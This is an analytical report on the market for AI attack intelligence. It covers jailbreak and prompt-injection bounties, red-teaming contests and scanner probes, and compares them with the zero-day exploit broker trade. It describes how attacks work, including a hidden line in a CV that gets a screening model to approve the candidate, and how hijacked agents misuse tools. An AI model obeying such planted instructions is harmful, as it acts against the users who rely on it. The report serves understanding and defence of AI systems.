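# The commercial market for AI attack intelligence and its dual-use risks

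## What AI attack intelligence is and how money moves through the market

AI attack intelligence is information about working attacks on AI models and applications that people sell or share so that others can act on it. In this small market, firms pay independent researchers for ways to make AI models misbehave, check that the attacks work, and resell the results, usually by subscription. Their customers are businesses that run chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems and want to know which attacks to expect next. Information that helps defend a system can often be used to attack one. As with the older markets for software flaws, this raises the question of whether charging for such information keeps it from criminals or mainly from defenders who cannot pay.

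### The vocabulary

Suppose an AI company has trained its chat model never to reveal how a film ends. An input that gets the model to reveal the ending anyway is a jailbreak. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user that aims to get around restrictions on its output. Real restrictions cover things like malware and weapons. A guardrail is any safeguard meant to stop the forbidden output. It can be part of the model, such as a trained habit of refusing, or separate from it, such as a second program that checks each reply for spoilers and blocks any that contain them.

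In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the user overrides an application's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

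The remaining terms describe what people make from attacks. An attack collection (also called a "jailbreak corpus") is a set of saved attacks, such as forty inputs that revealed film endings, with notes on which models each one worked on and what came back. A detection signature is a rule or small classifier that flags any new question resembling one in the collection. A probe is a script that tests a model with attacks, for example by sending it the forty inputs every night and counting the endings in its replies. In NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a free tool with more than 190 probes, the probes only send the prompts, and separate "detectors" check the replies. A feed is a subscription that keeps delivering new material of this sort.

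### One finding, from discovery to publication

Suppose a finder, the person who discovers an attack, has an input that makes models from three companies reveal film endings. She takes it to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, whose terms (last updated in October 2026) describe the process in some detail.

She first submits an abstract containing a high-level summary and a list of the affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN tells her whether the finding is in scope and roughly what it might pay, and she decides whether to submit the full details. No money has moved yet. As far as anyone knows, she is the only person who could misuse the attack, and she has little reason not to use it or sell it elsewhere beyond her own scruples and the hope of a bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw).

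If she goes ahead, 0DIN tries to validate the attack within two weeks. They then agree on a contract, and 0DIN pays her within 30 days, after seeing a government photo ID. She has to keep the attack secret until publication. 0DIN acts as an intermediary, a firm that buys findings and passes them to its customers. It stores her attack on its servers with everyone else's, so a dishonest employee or a break-in could expose the whole collection at once.

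The next party is the provider, the company that develops or serves the affected model and can fix it. Once the contract is in place, 0DIN looks for a security contact at the company and sends an overview, and the company can opt in to the full report. The terms set no charge for this, so each of the three providers gets its warning without paying anyone. At this point, the message is more likely to go unread than to be misused by the provider, because when a company publishes no formal contact, 0DIN guesses at one, such as the general support address.

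Money enters the chain through customers, who pay for a subscription and receive a written report, a signature and, where 0DIN has one, a probe. When the feed started, its head promised in *ODIN Product Launch* (Figueroa, 2025) that a validated jailbreak would reach it "within hours" and that a companion scanner would automatically turn it into tests. At that speed, a customer may well have the attack before any provider has acted on it. Mozilla treats this as a selling point, and its *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* (April 2026) offers paying customers "advance notice of emerging techniques before they're publicly known". Anyone with the right login at a subscribing firm could now also misuse the film-ending attack.

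The last stage is publication, which a flaw may never reach. 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. The finder can take public credit, and a probe for the attack may go into Mozilla's free library. Nobody pays at this stage, and anyone can read the result, including people who run an old model on which the attack still works.

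Other firms use different business models. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* places 0DIN in the tradition of iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, two intermediaries that bought ordinary software flaws from outsiders. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* describes a business that uses a network of over 23,000 "red teamers", people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and sells automated testing and live protection both to AI labs and to companies that use their models. Google and some other providers buy reports about their own products directly, while NVIDIA gives its scanner away. Two more distantly related groups are exploit brokers, who resell working software attacks mostly to governments, and criminal sellers.

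### Why a test is also a demonstration

A probe has to send a real attack, because a harmless imitation would prove nothing about the model. Anyone who has the probe therefore has a working attack. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the scanner that NVIDIA now distributes, compares adding a new probe to adding a proof-of-concept exploit to Metasploit, a free framework of working software exploits. The scanner also keeps a "hitlog" of every prompt that made the target fail, together with the reply. Developers can use the hitlog to fix their own chatbot, but anyone who runs the scanner against somebody else's chatbot gets a list of ways to attack it.

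The sellers know their product is dual-use in this sense. The feed's launch notice, Product Hunt's *0DIN.ai Threat Intel*, advertises it to both defensive and offensive operators. Offensive operators can be legitimate customers too. The maker's comment under the notice mentions teams doing penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner has ordered.

Signatures reveal less, because a customer can run a filter without seeing the inputs behind it. For example, 0DIN now offers SusFactor, a classifier it trained on thousands of human-verified attacks from its bounty programme. Keeping those attacks hidden from buyers seems a real gain in safety, although an attacker with access to the filter could keep rewording an attack until its score dropped.

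A collection of attacks that can train a filter can also train an attacker, which makes the collection more sensitive than any single entry in it. Derczynski and colleagues, for example, describe a testing module that fine-tunes a language model on past dialogues in which some model failed. The fine-tuned model learns to produce new attacks and adapt them to the target's replies.

### Three properties of information as a good

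The subscription business is possible because a jailbreak is often just a piece of text that can be copied for almost nothing, so an intermediary can pay for a finding once and deliver it to any number of customers. But the same ease of copying makes a finding hard to keep exclusive. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, a security researcher's account of trying to sell software exploits, Miller (2007) points out that a seller cannot give up what she knows and can only agree not to share it. Subscribers could share findings too, so the intermediary has to rely on their discretion as well as the seller's.

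The second property is that a buyer cannot judge the item before seeing it. Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers do not know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Miller ran into this problem in practice. The main buying programmes of the day required the exploit before making an offer, and even a vague description could be enough for a skilled buyer to find the flaw alone. The problem is probably worse for jailbreaks, because a one-sentence summary may be all a buyer needs to reproduce one. 0DIN's abstract stage reduces the problem but does not remove it.

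Leppälä (2013) argues in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that the paradox is milder than it looks, because buyers can often tell in advance whether information is relevant to them and their doubt shifts to whether the seller can get it and will reliably disclose it. This fits a feed rather well. A bank whose chatbot runs on a particular model knows that it wants attacks on that model, but it cannot easily tell from outside whether the seller's attacks are real and new, so it ends up buying on reputation.

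Third, the information loses value once others know it. Miller describes its value going from extremely high to almost zero in an instant, when someone announces the flaw or the maker ships a patch. Even an unrelated update can have the same effect. Derczynski and colleagues note that AI providers change their models while customers are using them, sometimes from one day to the next. A jailbreak can therefore stop working without anyone having announced anything.

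Once the film-ending attack is public, many more people will try it, so a defending company needs the signature more than it did the week before. But by then the company can write one itself from the published details, so a subscriber is paying for the head start.

### Flaws in a model and flaws in an application

0DIN separates flaws in the model itself from flaws in the software around it. A prompt injection in an application qualifies only if it leads to someone reading data, changing data or running commands without permission. In the recruiter example, the model's tendency to obey a line in a CV is a weakness of the model. If the recruiter's software also lets the model send interview invitations unsupervised, the application allows that weakness to lead to an action. The software's maker can fix this without changing the model, for instance by having a person approve each invitation.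 David C passes on the rule that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person.

SecurityWeek reported that Google's AI bounty programme excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections as "content-related issues", though Google still wants to hear about them. Yet *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google staff Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, lists data theft and rogue actions that result from indirect prompt injection as covered. The two accounts are consistent if Google pays for an attack's effect on a product rather than for the technique used.

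The distinction matters because the two kinds of flaw are not fixed in the same way. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries in a way that guarantees the database will never treat the visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model predicts the next token, a small chunk of text, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and warns readers against any product that claims to "stop" it. Blocking known phrases is weak protection because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways.

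Jailbreaks are hard to patch for a related reason. A provider teaches a model to refuse through training, and NIST notes that the model can understand inputs which that training never covered. The provider can make a reported attack fail more often by training on it and close variants, or by adding a filter. But there is no faulty line of code to correct, so no one can declare the flaw gone. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its files, the provider also can't update the copies already in circulation. 0DIN therefore has different publication rules for applications and models. It gives an application's maker up to 120 days from first contact before publishing the details, but it sets no deadline for a model flaw and waits until it judges that the flaw has faded.

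One attack also often works on several companies' models. NIST calls such attacks transferable and notes that the same techniques for getting around restrictions often work on different kinds of models. This is probably because providers train similar systems on overlapping text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. Of the 31 public disclosures in 0DIN's overview, 29 have "Multiple Model" in the title. That share surely overstates how common transfer is, because 0DIN chooses what to publish and finders have good reason to try a promising attack on more than one model. It still shows that transfer is routine among the attacks that get sold.

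Transfer between models favours an intermediary that buys attacks across the whole industry. 0DIN's *Program Scope* names models from fourteen developers, whereas a provider's own bounty covers its own products. Transfer also complicates repair. If one of the three companies fixes its model so that it no longer reveals film endings, the finder's text still works on the other two. Under 0DIN's publication rule, the slowest of the three may in effect determine how long only paying customers have the details.

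## What the trade in software exploits shows about selling attacks

Long before anyone sold jailbreaks, firms were buying software flaws from strangers and warning subscribers about them early. This older trade deals in exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to break into a phone or computer. The most valuable exploits rely on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Two kinds of firm buy zero-days, and they differ mainly in whether they tell the maker.

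### Two ways to make money from a flaw

In 2002 the American security firm iDefense began paying outside researchers for unpublished software flaws. It reported each flaw to the software's maker and sent its own subscribers an early warning. TippingPoint, which sold network devices that block attacks, followed in 2005 with the Zero Day Initiative. It used the flaws it bought to write filters for those devices, which protected customers before the maker had a fix, without their needing to see the details. The AI trade would call iDefense's product a report and TippingPoint's a detection signature. The Zero Day Initiative now belongs to Trend Micro and gives makers 120 days before it publishes, the same limit 0DIN sets for applications.

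Both firms made their money in the time between buying a flaw and the software's maker fixing it. They benefited when the maker was slow, but by reporting the flaw they had started the process that would lead to a fix.

Exploit brokers want the flaws they buy to stay unpatched. Former leaders of the French exploit seller Vupen founded Zerodium, which published its first price list in 2015. Crowdfense followed in 2017 and the Russian firm Operation Zero in 2021. Their customers are mostly governments that want to get into phones. Operation Zero does not tell software makers about the flaws it buys and says it sells only to customers outside NATO, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026). Brian Gorenc, who ran the Zero Day Initiative, said exploits bought at the prices brokers offer "certainly aren't being used to generate patches",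 as Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves* reported.

Brokers can outbid software makers by a wide margin. When the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015, no maker had paid more than $120,000 for a single flaw, according to eWeek's *Demand for Zero-Day Flaws Drives Bug Bounties to Exceed $1 Million*. A good exploit can be worth more to a spy agency, which can use it against many targets for years, than to a maker, which might have found the flaw anyway.

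The two businesses are less separate than they were. In 2026 NDAY Security announced that its testing product for corporate defenders would include a feed of exploits from the broker Crowdfense. The exploits target flaws that are already public, so the feed contains no zero-days. But Crowdfense is still selling working attacks to defenders as tests, which is very close to what AI intermediaries do with probes.

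### How a broker sale works

A sale often starts with the broker's published list of targets and maximum prices. Brokers offer the most for a full chain, a set of exploits that together give complete control of a device. SC Magazine reported that Crowdfense's 2024 programme offered between $10,000 and $9 million per submission and priced partial chains case by case.

The seller of an exploit has to prove that it works without giving it away. She can run it against a phone the buyer supplies, but a buyer who controls the phone can record much of what happens on it. The two sides can also use a broker. In 2012 a broker known as the Grugq arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000 and took a 15 per cent commission, according to Forbes reporting collected in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). Some sellers accept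 the risk. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* (2026) describes contracts under which Operation Zero paid nothing until it was satisfied that the code worked.

Next, the parties settle who else may have the exploit. A second customer who uses it carelessly could get it noticed and the underlying flaw fixed, so buyers pay extra to be the only customer. Leaked emails from the Italian spyware firm Hacking Team show that it paid $45,000 in 2013 for a Flash exploit that its author could keep selling to others. The firm later paid $80,500 for exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit. The two exploits targeted different programs, so exclusivity may not account for the whole difference in price.

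Buyers pay in instalments. Hacking Team paid half the price of the Flash exploit upfront and the rest in two monthly parts. This protects the buyer, who can stop paying if the software's maker fixes the flaw in the meantime. An update may also break the exploit without fixing the flaw, so sellers offer support as well. One of the contracts Zetter describes included at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

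When the maker patches the flaw, the exploit loses most of its value to an agency that wants to break into up-to-date phones, but it may still be useful to others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit kit covering software released between 2019 and 2023. During 2025 the group saw the kit used first by a customer of a surveillance company, then by suspected Russian spies, and finally by criminals operating from China. The kit did not work on the latest iPhone software, but many people had not updated. The group does not know how the kit changed hands and suspects a market for "second hand" exploits.

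### Advertised prices and documented sales

The best-known prices in this market are mostly offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices*, an unsigned compilation, is useful because it grades every figure by the evidence behind it, but it contains mistakes and is best checked against other sources. The table combines some of the compilation's figures with Zetter's account of the court papers, Zerodium's 2019 prices from Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* (2019), and Crowdfense's prices from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* (2024).

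| Year | Exploit | Price | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 2007 | Linux flaw, Charlie Miller to a US agency | $50,000 | Sale, seller's own account |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit, to a US contractor | $250,000 | Sale, press report |
| 2013 | Flash exploit, to Hacking Team | $45,000 | Sale, leaked emails |
| 2015 | iPhone full chain, Zerodium | $500,000, briefly $1 million | Offer |
| 2016 | Unlocking one iPhone model, Azimuth to the FBI | $900,000 | Sale, press report |
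| 2019 | iPhone attack needing no click, Zerodium | up to $2 million | Offer |
| 2022 | Stolen tool, Peter Williams to Operation Zero | about $240,000 | Contract, court papers |
| 2023 | Stolen tool, Williams to Operation Zero | $2 million | Contract, court papers |
| 2023 | Phone full chain, Operation Zero | up to $20 million | Offer |
| 2024 | Phone attack by text message, no click, Crowdfense | up to $9 million | Offer |

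Prices offered for exploits have clearly risen, and the usual explanation is that phones have become harder to break into, but prices can also fall. In 2019 Zerodium cut its price for an iPhone attack that needs one click, after a glut described in Vice's *Exploit Sellers Say There Are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*. A director at Crowdfense told Vice that many of the new exploit chains were not good enough for intelligence work.

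It is harder to say how far real payments fall below the offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices* estimates that brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum. Its main example compares Operation Zero's $20 million offer with the $1.3 million Williams received for eight tools, or about $162,000 each. The comparison is unfair because the $20 million was for a complete attack on a phone, whereas Williams sold components, and the $1.3 million leaves out instalments that his contracts promised. Zetter notes that Williams's $2 million contract matched a bounty that Operation Zero had advertised a few months earlier. So the broker agreed to at least one of its advertised prices, though outsiders don't know how much of it Williams collected.

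### The Peter Williams case

Trenchant is the exploit-making arm of the US defence contractor L3Harris. It grew out of two Australian firms, one of which, Azimuth, had unlocked an iPhone for the FBI. Few sellers of attacks have restricted their products as tightly as Trenchant, which sold only to the US government and close allies and kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet.

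Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was a senior employee with access to that network. In April 2022 he opened an email account as "John Taylor", contacted Operation Zero and agreed to sell it an exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. Over the next three years he stole at least eight tools. He copied them onto a portable drive in Washington and Sydney, removed anything that pointed to him or his employer, and sent each one under a separate contract.

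Trenchant learned of the leak in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, and apparently only because the FBI told it that a foreign broker had some of its code. It had just made Williams general manager, and it had him oversee the internal inquiry, which concluded that nobody had broken into the network. A subordinate of Williams lost his job over the leak and says he had nothing to do with it. In June 2025, while the FBI was already investigating, Williams signed a contract for another $500,000.

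He confessed that August and pleaded guilty in October to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026).

The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) puts the payments to Williams at $1.3 million. Zetter found that the contracts promised more than $4 million in total, and that the court papers do not make clear whether Williams collected more than the $1.3 million. The $35 million loss that prosecutors cited came from Williams's own estimate of what two of the eight tools were worth to Trenchant. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, as Zetter reported in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days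 to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* (2026). None of these sums measures harm to the people whose devices the tools might have opened. Prosecutors said that buyers had "likely" used the exploits against many victims, but the court sealed the statements on the damage.

On the day of the sentence, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associates. One of the five is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang known for ransomware. The Treasury also confirmed that Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams had noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he carried on selling. The Coruna kit may also be linked to the case. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, cites a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees say that Trenchant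 built at least part of the kit. The idea that it leaked through Williams is speculation.

Trenchant's restrictions on who could buy its tools did little to stop someone who could already copy them. High pay didn't prevent the thefts either. Prosecutors say Williams earned more than $2.25 million from his job while they were going on. Once Operation Zero had the tools, Trenchant could no longer control who received them, because Operation Zero had its own customers.

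An AI intermediary is in a weaker position in most respects. Its attack collection is largely text, which an employee could photograph on a screen, and it delivers parts of that collection to subscribers whose staff it has never met. It would also struggle to prove a leak. Somebody recognised Trenchant's code in a foreign broker's possession, but a jailbreak is harder to trace because two people could easily find the same one independently. The intermediary's one advantage is that a stolen jailbreak would probably sell for far less than $240,000, so a thief has less reason to take the risk.

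### Export rules, sanctions and the Pall Mall Process

Governments have three main ways of controlling the exploit trade, and all three predate any market in jailbreaks.

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states agree on which military and dual-use goods need an export licence. In 2013 they added items related to "intrusion software" to the list. To meet the definition, software must be designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path of execution so that outside instructions can run. The licence requirement covers products that create, control or deliver such software and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself. After complaints from security researchers, the members agreed in 2017 to exempt know-how shared to get a flaw fixed.

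An attack collection fits this definition badly. A jailbreak is usually a passage of ordinary language, which is hard to call software. The countermeasures in the rules are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Training a model to refuse isn't such a technique, although a separate filter that inspects replies might count as a monitoring tool. When a model obeys a line hidden in a CV, the program running the model still executes exactly as its makers wrote it, so prompt injection doesn't clearly fit the phrase about outside instructions, even though the wording sounds a lot like it.

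A probe is software built to deliver attacks. It would need a licence only if what it delivers counts as intrusion software, so most probes fall outside the rules for the same reasons the attacks do. The most likely exception is a probe whose hidden instructions make an AI agent run commands on someone's computer, since the result looks much like an ordinary break-in. Software that anyone can freely obtain is exempt in any case, including scanners like garak. A licensing authority could interpret the rules differently, but there is little in the text to support that.

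Sanctions depend less on what the product is. The State Department imposed them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law against foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from serious theft of American trade secrets. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that this was the law's first use and that its targets were brokers who had acquired and resold stolen technology. It adds that the Justice Department prosecuted the original thief separately. An American firm's secret attack collection could well qualify as a trade secret. If an insider sold it to a foreign broker, the law might apply, provided the theft threatened national security or the economy seriously enough. The law would not apply to someone who sold the same broker a jailbreak they had discovered themselves, because they would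 not have stolen it.

The Treasury used a broader power, an executive order on harmful cyber activity from abroad. Whether the order applies depends on the activity's purpose and likely consequences, such as the theft of money or personal data on a scale that threatens the country. A foreign seller of prompt injections that empty bank accounts could plausibly meet that test, but someone selling harmless information, such as film endings, could not.

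Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the harm from commercial hacking tools, and a code of practice for states followed in 2025. The code's language is the widest of the three, covering firms that sell products for penetrating or interfering with computer systems, including sellers of flaws and exploits. It could also cover a business that sells working prompt injections. But the code is voluntary and addresses governments, so it puts no duty on intermediaries or finders.

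### What AI bug finding does to exploit prices

AI systems now find software flaws in large numbers. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that this may not make exploits cheap, because an exploit's price is different from the cost of producing it. In their model, the price depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce and exclusive it is, the legal risk, and what substitutes are available. Cheaper production affects scarcity, but the other factors have to be assessed separately.

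They also separate a suspected flaw from a confirmed one. If $C_G$ is the cost of generating reports, $C_V$ the cost of checking them, $N_c$ the number of reports and $\pi_s$ the share that turn out to be real, then

$$\text{cost per confirmed flaw} = \frac{C_G + C_V}{N_c \cdot \pi_s}$$

Checking the flaws an AI model reports can cost as much as finding them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 submitted 112 reports on the Firefox browser, and Mozilla accepted 22 as security flaws. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking the reports could cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted flaw, assuming each report takes an expert half an hour to two hours. By comparison, a later campaign with Anthropic's Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs and produced several dozen findings, or at most about $830 each in computing costs.

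Turning a confirmed flaw into a usable exploit takes more work. In a further experiment, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 and got two crude browser exploits, which worked only with some of the browser's protections switched off. Mythos Preview has since written exploits on its own, so that figure is a poor guide to what an exploit costs to make now. The paper forecasts that unchecked reports will become cheap, that well-documented reports with a fix will gain value, and that reliable full exploit chains will remain a separate and expensive product.

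AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* reaches a similar view from broker prices, which kept rising when a glut of flaws should have lowered them. AISLE sells security products, so it has an interest in the answer. Its evidence is also weaker than it looks, because prices began rising years before AI could find serious flaws, and they are offers rather than completed sales.

AI's effect on how long an exploit lasts may matter more. Ellis argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) that AI is shortening the useful life of exploits while also helping people make them faster. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 alone, any of which could have been in a broker's stock. Chauvin expects in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026) that AI bug finding will eventually favour defenders, after a rough 2026 and 2027 in which fixes reach users too slowly. If exploits do expire sooner,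 buyers have good reason to pay less up front and more in instalments. The most recent sale with public contract terms, Williams's in June 2025, is too early to test any of this.

### A phone exploit and a jailbreak compared

No exploit broker appears to advertise a price for AI jailbreaks. The "jailbreak" on Zerodium's list is an attack that removes the restrictions on an iPhone. Operation Zero comes closest, having looked for ways to extract personal data that people upload to AI applications, according to the Treasury. AI companies' bounties suggest that jailbreaks are priced far below phone exploits. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one jailbreak that would defeat its safeguards on a whole set of biology questions, while brokers offer millions for a phone exploit.

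Much of this difference comes from what the buyer gets. A phone exploit gives access to someone else's messages, which few other methods do reliably. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, but a government that wants such answers can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Prompt injection is a more natural product for a broker than a jailbreak, because an attack on an AI assistant that reads a target's email also gives access to that person's secrets.

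A 2017 RAND study of about 200 zero-day exploits put their average life at 6.9 years. Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for jailbreaks, but there is reason to expect shorter lives, at least on models that the provider runs itself. Every use of a jailbreak on these models passes through the provider's servers, where the provider can record and study it. Apple can't monitor exploits running on people's phones in this way.

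Patching fails for different reasons in software and in AI models. Apple can usually remove a specific flaw for good, but people then have to install the update, and Coruna's later users depended on victims who hadn't. An AI provider can change its hosted model for everyone overnight but can't be sure the weakness is gone.

Software exploits also often work only on particular versions of a product. The makers of Coruna needed 23 exploits to cover about four years of software for one brand of phone. A buyer first offered Miller $80,000 for his Linux flaw on condition that it worked on a particular version of Linux, and he settled for $50,000 without the condition. A jailbreak that transfers between companies' models needs no such tailoring, so its finder has more possible customers.

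The last difference is that a jailbreak is harder to verify than an exploit. An exploit either takes over the phone or doesn't, and Operation Zero could check that before paying. A jailbreak might succeed four times in ten, and someone then has to judge whether the replies are dangerous or just sound dangerous. Unlike Williams and his peers, though, a jailbreak seller can demonstrate her attack without revealing it. She can run it from her own account and show the buyer only the model's replies, but the buyer then has to trust that she didn't write them herself.

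## How attacks are bought from finders, and what the payments favour

Someone who finds a new jailbreak can sell it to an intermediary, use it in a contest or report it to the company whose model it breaks. The same attack might earn $500 from one buyer, $50,000 from another and nothing from a third. Reporting it to one buyer can disqualify it with the next.

### Selling to 0DIN

Mozilla's 0DIN buys flaws in most widely used models. As in the film-ending example, the finder first submits an abstract, and a contract and payment follow after two weeks of validation. The price range she gets for her abstract is not an offer. 0DIN calls its bounties discretionary, and its terms let Mozilla use all submissions, apparently including those it doesn't buy. Arrow's problem therefore arises here too, because a finder who sends the full text and then dislikes the price has already given Mozilla the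 information.

0DIN publishes two price lists, which conflict on jailbreaks. Under its terms, 0DIN pays up to $500 for low-severity flaws, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. On a separate scope page, it sets prices by type of model flaw.

| Flaw in a model | Grade in the terms | Most that grade pays | Scope page, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing the model's hidden instructions | Low | $500 | $100 |
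| Jailbreak | Low to high | $5,000 | $500 to $1,000 |
| Escaping the restrictions on code the model runs | Medium | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Planting harmful or misleading data | High | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Extracting the model's weights | Severe | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The terms have the later date, October 2026, but they refer finders to the scope page for current information. So $500 to $1,000 is the safer expectation for a jailbreak, and a $5,000 payment would be exceptional, if 0DIN ever makes one. Perhaps few finders can collect the $100 for hidden instructions, because the scope page lists that flaw as "N/A" in its entries for individual models.

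Finders can earn much more for prompt injections in applications than for jailbreaks. The terms grade an injection that leaks data as low to medium, one that changes data as medium to high, and one that runs commands as high to severe. A finder could earn thirty times as much for an injection that runs commands as for a $500 jailbreak.

0DIN also has rules for sharing bounties when several people report the same flaw. For a low-severity flaw, the first person to report it gets the full bounty, the second gets 50 per cent and the third 20 per cent, while later reporters get only a share of the credit. Three reports of a $500 flaw therefore cost 0DIN $850 ($500 + $250 + $100). For more serious flaws, everyone who reports within seven days of the first report splits one bounty, with something extra for a better report. Three people who sent equally good reports of a $2,500 flaw in that time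 would get about $833 each.

Under the low-severity rule, a finder loses less money when someone else files the same attack first. The rule also gives a finder a reason to share an attack with two friends, since three people who file the same $500 attack collect $350 more in total than one person would. An ID check stops one person from posing as three, but it can't show whether three real people worked independently.

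Under the two rules, finders can also earn the same amount for jailbreaks of different value. A $1,000 jailbreak is above the ceiling for low severity, so it presumably counts as medium. If one other person reports it that week, its finder gets $500, the same as the first finder of a $500 jailbreak.

0DIN accepts only flaws that are "original, unreported / non-public" and affect the latest generation of a model. For low-severity flaws, it explicitly excludes any already disclosed to the provider. A finder who warns the provider first may therefore lose the bounty. The safest way to get paid is to report the flaw to 0DIN and let it contact the provider once the contract is in place.

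### Contests

Contests are one way to buy attacks in bulk. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a month-long challenge. Gray Swan (2025) described it as the largest public safety test of AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as chat. Participants tried to get each of 22 anonymised models to do 44 forbidden things, such as giving up a secret or misusing a tool in a simulated environment. Some attacked through the chat, and others hid instructions in data that the agent's tools returned. They made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times.

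The organisers paid out $171,800 in prizes, which gives

$$\frac{\$171{,}800}{62{,}000} \approx \$2.77 \text{ per success}$$

The cheapest jailbreak on 0DIN's list costs about 180 times as much as the contest paid per successful attack, but the two figures measure different things. A success in the contest was one person getting one model to produce one forbidden behaviour. Participants broke all 22 models on all 44 behaviours, so the 968 pairings of model and behaviour averaged 64 successes and about $177 in prizes each. That still isn't the price of a technique, because one technique might break dozens of pairings. A bounty, by contrast, buys a single attack that is new to the buyer, with a written report and a promise of secrecy.

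Most of the successful attacks earned nothing. Only 161 of the thousands of participants won money, and the ten highest-ranked shared about $53,700, nearly a third of the total paid. The other 151 winners averaged about $780. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the institute, which may have been worth more to some than the cash.

The contest was a good deal for the labs that sponsored it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others contributed to the prizes and received the full set of attacks. They could test their next models against these attacks, including ones that had worked only on a competitor's model.

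In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a $300,000 prompt injection competition. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in 2024, people could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said fewer people are both able and willing to do it.

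The new Arena therefore has beginners' exercises, training certificates and a route into paid testing work. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI labs, sometimes on models without guardrails. Participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. The public contests help Gray Swan find people for the private ones, and sponsors may be paying partly for that.

### What providers pay for

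OpenAI runs separate programmes for software flaws, hijacked agents and dangerous biology, and it pays for jailbreaks only in the last.

| Programme | What it buys | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Software flaws in products such as ChatGPT | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, ways round account bans | $7,500 | Public |
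| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Google AI programme | Security flaws and abuse in AI products | $30,000 | Public |

OpenAI quadrupled its security rewards in November 2026. The new maximum is $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI pays $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and $100,000 for an exceptional one, plus bonuses for quality, loyalty and taking part in timed campaigns (Schock, 2026, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*). It also announced a security "sprint" with outside researchers using AI (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

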